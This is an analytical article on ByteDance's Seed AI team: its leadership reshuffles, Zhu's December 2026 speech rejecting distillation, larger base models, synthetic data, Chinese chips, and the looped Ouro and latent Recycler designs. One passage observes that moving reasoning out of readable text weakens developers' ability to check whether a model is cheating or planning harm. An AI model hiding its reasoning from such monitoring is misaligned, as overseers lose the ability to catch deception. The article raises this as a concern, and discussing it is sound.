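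Despite the timing, DeepSeek's success probably wasn't the reason ByteDance approached Wu. ByteDance is unlikely to have found, persuaded and hired a vice-president of Google DeepMind in the few weeks after R1, and Liang had made recruitment and basic research his priorities a year earlier. DeepSeek's success may still have affected how much authority Wu received on arrival.

Seed's language models still did not catch up after Wu took charge of them. Seed 2.0, a key model released under him, came out in February 2026 to a muted response, according to 陈 and 高. Rival models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot were clearly better at coding. Seed did much better in video, where its Seedance 2.0 drew wide attention that month. At a meeting in July, Zhang Yiming told staff that he could accept models that lagged behind the industry for a while. He does not expect Seed to match the best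 models before 2029 or 2030, according to 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (December 2026). If Zhu had been the main obstacle, Seed would probably have made more progress after he lost control of research.

The unstable training run of late 2025 began months after Wu had taken over the base models, so it can't explain the February change, and there is little reason to blame Zhu in particular for it. The teams changed both the model's architecture and its training data before they could finish Doubao 2.0 in time for the Chinese New Year. Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, told LatePost that colleagues had proposed some of the technical solutions months earlier. 雷峰网 reports that the team went back to the original proposal after long discussion and testing. That sounds like the slow coordination Wu had already noticed, which had outlasted his first reforms. The trouble may have strengthened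 the case for putting all of Seed under one person in October, but neither account of that change mentions a connection.

### Did ByteDance separate research from applications?

In February 2025, ByteDance explained the arrangement as a division of labour, and there were practical reasons for one. Seed was growing towards 1,000 people and absorbing what remained of AI Lab, including robotics and AI for science, which had little to do with the Doubao app. Wu's expertise was in building foundation models and Zhu's in running products. For eight months they were responsible for separate areas and reported to the same boss.

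This explanation fits the later changes less well, because ByteDance has been bringing applied work closer to research, under the people who run research. If the aim was to keep the two apart, ByteDance had no need to put Zhu under the head of research in October. The four August departments divide the work more clearly, but they all belong to the foundation-model organisation and answer to Wu Yonghui. In November 2026 ByteDance also moved the developers of Volcano Ark, the platform through which it sells access to its models, from the cloud business into Seed, leaving only sales and customer delivery behind. The developers' head, Wu Di, now reports to Xiang Liang, with a secondary line to the cloud business's president, according to DoNews's *字节组织架构新调整* (2026).

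The February change looks like a real division of labour, made more urgent by DeepSeek, and the later ones look like centralisation under Wu. Zhu lost authority in both, but he was not the only one. Li Hang, who had moved under Wu in 2025, gave up Seed's robotics team in 2026 and became an adviser on academic partnerships, according to AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources*. Zhou Chang, the former Alibaba researcher, took over the team. In August, Zhou lost part of his own research to the language-model group, and reports of his departure followed.

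Elsewhere at ByteDance, Kelly Zhang, once head of the China business, became an internal adviser, and Chen Lin, Zhu's predecessor at Toutiao, confirmed in November 2026 that he had left. 字母榜 describes a generation of managers from the mobile internet years making way for younger AI specialists. Zhu belongs to that generation, but he still runs a department, and in December 2026 he explained Seed's technical thinking in public.

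## Zhu's December 2026 speech on how ByteDance builds its models

Zhu gave the speech in Beijing on 3 December 2026, at the award ceremony for the ByteDance Scholarship, which the company started in 2021 for young AI researchers. According to 凤凰网科技's *2026字节跳动奖学金公布* (2026), the 24 winners, 23 of them doctoral students, each received 200,000 yuan. It describes Zhu as a head of post-training for Seed's large models, a broader description than his post in consumer chat would suggest.

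Seed published the text the next day, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次披露AGI路线* (2026) reprinted it in full. Zhu said "we" almost throughout, so it is hard to tell his own opinions from the company's. ByteDance would probably like to hire the people he was addressing.

He began with mathematics, saying that in little more than a year AI had gone from gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad to solving the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks AI could matter as much as the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. But he also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, is still in its "prologue". Much of his argument depends on this, because if the race has a long way to go, a good model this year is worth less than knowing how to build better ones later.

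### Why Seed does not copy stronger models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and any reasoning it writes out, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Zhu agreed that this works and called it the easiest way to release a capable model within a few months, but said Seed had discussed it and decided against it.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and a model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone. Zhu based part of his case on a forecast that the steps will become harder to read as models do more of their thinking in latent space, as numbers inside the model instead of words. He said the reasoning that outsiders can still collect will look odd, and copying it will be less and less useful.

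This is plausible, and Seed is working on models that reason this way, but it is not a reason to avoid distillation today. Even a model with unreadable thoughts has to give readable answers and working code, which competitors could still copy.

Zhu gave more weight to a different problem, which is that distilled data hide how good a team's own work is. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data during post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how much its pre-training contributed. Here is an invented example, with made-up test scores:

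| | Seed's own post-training data | Distilled data added |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A, old pre-training method | 50 | 78 |
| Base model B, better pre-training method | 60 | 79 |

With its own data, the team can see that the new method raises the score by about ten points. After it adds the distilled data, both models have learned most of what the test requires from the same outside source, and the gap shrinks to one point. If scores normally vary by two points between runs, the team can't tell whether the new method helped. It might abandon a real improvement and build its next model on the worse method. According to the summary by 邓 and 张, the team also doesn't know how the other developer constructed the data, so it can't learn from that process.

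The team could get around this by testing its base models before post-training, or by post-training a second copy without the distilled data. Zhu cited a measurement from before post-training, saying that the pre-training loss of Seed's internal models, a measure of their errors in predicting text, had fallen fairly fast in 2026. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model will later learn to reason well, and post-training a second copy takes extra computing power. So distillation makes good feedback harder to get, and a team with a deadline may decide to do without that feedback.

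Neither argument applies to distillation within Seed. If Seed trains a small chat model on the outputs of its own larger model, it can inspect the larger model and knows how the data was generated. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) noted that the original report of the policy did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

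### Zhang Yiming's decision

The policy was already known inside ByteDance. Citing company insiders, 罗 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, reported that Zhang Yiming told the Seed meeting in July 2026 that the team should not use other people's outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings, even if it fell behind for a while. 罗 also reported that ByteDance strictly forbids distilling open-source models and monitors API calls (requests from one program to another) to help enforce its limits. Anthropic has accused several companies of distilling its Claude models, but not Seed. This is some outside evidence that Seed follows the policy, though Anthropic could only list the distillation it had noticed.

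Zhang gave a different reason from Zhu's. He said distillation copies what Claude can already do, so a developer can keep getting closer to Claude but will find it very hard to overtake, 陈 and 高 reported. This seems the weaker argument, because a team could start from a distilled model and improve it with reinforcement learning, perhaps beyond Claude on tasks where a program can check the answers. Zhu's objection would still apply to that team, because it would not know how good its own pre-training was.

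Seed had at least three heated internal debates about distillation, and Zhang vetoed it each time, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026). The debates reportedly followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, the deployment of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The article gives no source for this. If the account is right, some people at Seed wanted to distil, and in his December speech Zhu was defending the founder's decision. His own position in the debates is unknown.

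### What the policy may cost

One objection to avoiding distillation is that Seed will progress more slowly than rivals who use it. 钛媒体 said Seed 2.1 Pro ranked 21st on a global leaderboard of language models, which it did not name, while Kimi K3 ranked second and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all used distillation to some degree, and asked whether ByteDance's refusal was strategic patience or a fig leaf. Liang Rubo, the chief executive, told staff in mid-2026 that the gap with the leading foreign language models had widened.

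Weaker language models also pose a commercial risk, and 陈 and 高 reported that income was already affected. By their account, Volcano Engine has about half of China's market for model access and wants to raise its revenue from around 15 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 40 billion in 2026. ByteDance had planned to release its next language model, Doubao 2.2, in August but had not done so by 7 December, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*.

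Zhu acknowledged that if ByteDance fell behind or failed to lead, it could end up in a very difficult position or suffer serious consequences. But he said that taking shortcuts now would make it hard to get near the upper limit of intelligence, and that he wanted ByteDance to be a company with "faith and courage". He finished with "Because it is there", the mountaineer George Mallory's reason for wanting to climb Everest.

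That is more a statement of values than a reply to the commercial objection. Zhu didn't say how long ByteDance could afford to trail, or what result would make it reconsider. It can afford to wait longer than a start-up. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion for the year and $100 billion for 2027, according to 邓 and 张.

### A larger base model

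Zhu's alternative to distillation is scale. He said Seed believes in the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. For Seed's next generation, this means a base model (the product of pre-training) with more parameters. Zhu said a larger model can learn valuable patterns that are rare in its training data. Small models may do well on everyday tasks, he said, but their potential on unusual ones is limited.

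His own department's small chat models should also benefit from a better base model, since they are built from it.

Zhu used the same reasoning to explain why ByteDance has not invested in any other company that builds general-purpose models. He said ByteDance could see what the largest scale makes possible only by concentrating its computing power and data. But ByteDance's capital spending is in the tens of billions of dollars, so the price of a minority stake would probably not determine the size of Seed's next model. The argument makes more sense as a commitment to building its own models, and Zhu said a major breakthrough was impossible without them.

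He did not say how large the next model would be. In August, 陈 and 高 reported that ByteDance was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Xiang Liang would lead the project with Shen Ke, who is responsible for language pre-training data. The aim was to build a model much larger than competitors' models instead of chasing them at the current scale. A person close to Seed described the plan as "like a gamble".

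A day later the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). The sources said pre-training usually takes three to six months and ByteDance would decide the exact size later. Industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 at about 5 trillion, but Anthropic does not publish the figures. ByteDance may never release the model. TechNode noted in late August that the company had not officially announced it as a product.

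### Generating 1,000 trillion tokens to keep 100 trillion

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that training data should grow in proportion to model size, and people often summarise its result as about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 5-trillion-parameter model needs about 100 trillion tokens and a 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 200 trillion. The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, and many large models now use only some of them.

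Zhu said that frontier labs, his term for leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, may be pre-training on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. Perhaps at least half of those tokens are synthetic, meaning that models generated them. He added that a developer who wants 100 trillion synthetic tokens may have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard 90% of them, because the data must contain dense, high-quality reasoning.

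A rough calculation shows how expensive this would be. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If models of the same size did both jobs:

- Generating 1,000 trillion tokens: 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 units of computation
- Training on 200 trillion tokens: 6 × 200 = 1,200 units

Preparing the synthetic half of the data would then take about 1.7 times as much computation as the whole training run. A lab could use less computation by generating the data with a smaller model, but Zhu's point that synthetic data takes a lot of resources would still hold.

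All these data figures are guesses. Zhu attributed the 200 trillion to industry speculation and qualified the synthetic share and the 1,000 trillion with "may".

Synthetic data and distilled data can look alike, since a model wrote both, but Zhu's argument depends on who produced the data. If Seed generates its own, it can change the method and see the effect. But its models are weaker than the frontier labs' models, so it will probably have to discard more of what its own models write. The ban on distillation therefore makes the data problem harder.

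Zhu said the frontier labs also get more high-value data from their users. ByteDance has plenty of conversations from the many people who use its Doubao app, so he may have meant that data from professional work, such as programming, improves a model more than casual chat does.

### Seed-OSS and Chinese chips

Zhu thinks Chinese chips may become crucial for large-scale training. He said that Seed had pre-trained Seed-OSS, a family of open models it released in 2025, entirely on Chinese chips, and that the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of chips. He did not name the manufacturer or say how many chips Seed used or how fast they were.

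The main Seed-OSS model has 36 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of 5 trillion. It shows that ByteDance can complete a pre-training run on Chinese chips, but gives little evidence of whether a far larger cluster of them would run efficiently for months without constant faults.

Other Chinese developers are adapting their software to domestic chips. DeepSeek has optimised some of its calculations for Huawei's Ascend chips, and MiniMax runs its latest model on Chinese hardware, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. Both examples mainly concern running finished models, which is easier than pre-training them. The broker Citic Securities expects domestic chips to meet the training and running needs of more large models in 2027.

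### Ouro and Recycler

Zhu said that Seed has to get much more out of each calculation because it has fewer resources than the frontier labs. He described MegaScale, VeRL and Hyper-Connections, as well as two newer designs, Ouro and Recycler.

An ordinary transformer passes its data through each layer once. A looped transformer, such as Ouro, sends the data through the same group of layers several times:

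h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), h₃ = F(h₂), …

F is the group of layers and h is the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent its work so far. A group of 24 layers that runs four times does about as much computation as a 96-layer model but needs memory for only 24 layers of parameters. Zhu said Seed began exploring the idea in 2024, partly because it hoped extra passes would let a model reason more in latent space.

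Seed released four small Ouro models in October 2025. According to 邓 and 张, the approach got more attention almost a year later because of reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. Zhu said the Ouro models had confirmed that the method works, but he gave no results for a large model.

Recycler reduces the information a model loses when it writes out its reasoning. At each step the model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, uses it to choose one token, and starts the next step from that token. If the choice was nearly even between two words, the written word doesn't show it. Recycler reuses the hidden state to keep more of this information. Zhu said Seed developed Recycler at the end of 2025. ByteDance Seed lists the paper, which has "cost-free latent reasoning" in its title, under 25 October 2026.

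Both designs move reasoning out of readable text, as Zhu predicted for other companies' models. He mentioned this loss of readability only as a problem for people who want to copy a model. It is also a safety problem, because developers read a model's written reasoning to check whether the model is cheating or planning something harmful.

Zhu did not discuss safety or alignment in the speech, although Seed had announced its alignment department seven weeks earlier and some chat staff were due to move there. When he spoke of greater uncertainty, he meant ByteDance's chances in the race. He may have thought a scholarship ceremony was the wrong place for the subject, though he did talk about batteries and robots.

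### Science and robots

Zhu expects the next stage of AI to involve problems without known answers, where a model has to learn from what happens when it tries something. In July 2026 Seed released EdgeBench, a set of very long tasks that measures how well AI agents learn from their surroundings. Seed reports that the agents' progress follows a "log-sigmoid" curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Zhu called this a new scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's resources or experience and its performance.

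His examples from science were more practical:

- Protenix, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, beat DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 on a test called FoldBench-Corrected.
- PXDesign generates candidate proteins about ten times as efficiently as the usual methods.
- BAMBOO, a system for studying battery electrolytes, helped the carmaker BYD develop a battery that gains 400 km of range in five minutes.

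Zhu did not say how much of BYD's result was due to BAMBOO. ByteDance has also moved its drug-discovery team into a separate company, Anew Labs, which has four drugs in preclinical development.

For robots, Seed trains its general base model directly to produce movement commands. According to Deng and Zhang, it does not add a separate "action expert" to produce them. Zhu said the robot model still responds quickly, but gave no measurements.

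### Seed Edge and "Sharp Eye"

Zhu also said he wants research organised so that long-term work is protected, good ideas emerge, and promising results are quickly reproduced and scaled up.

His main example is Seed Edge, a department for exploratory research. ByteDance set it up in early 2025, around the time Wu Yonghui arrived, and exempted it from performance reviews and OKRs, the objectives and measurable results many technology companies set for staff. Researchers there built Ouro. It may take a year or more to learn whether a project like that works, and someone reviewed every six months might well avoid it.

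He described several ways of spreading information through the rest of Seed. At regular "Catch-up" meetings, all staff hear about the team's weaknesses as well as its successes. In "Seed Talk", researchers present their work to other groups. In a recent campaign called "Sharp Eye", employees point out problems in the business or its procedures and propose solutions. Zhu said Seed follows up on every suggestion and rewards everyone who makes one.

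These activities address the poor cooperation between groups that Wu found when he arrived. Zhu said the staff meetings were popular, but there is no independent evidence yet that any of this has improved the models. Exempting one department from reviews also does not change the incentives of the others.

### "We are not at the front"

Zhu said that ByteDance was not at the front of this wave of AI, that its gap with the frontier labs was still fairly large, and that he was not fully confident it could reach the world's leading level. He credited those labs with an early start, deeper research knowledge, more engineering experience and ample resources.

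One advance he credited to them, a new scaling law for test-time compute, dates from late 2024, when he was still head of Seed. He did not mention this in the speech, or say what Seed was prioritising at the time. He also said that AI had then improved at coding faster than ByteDance expected, a misjudgement that continued after Wu took over research.
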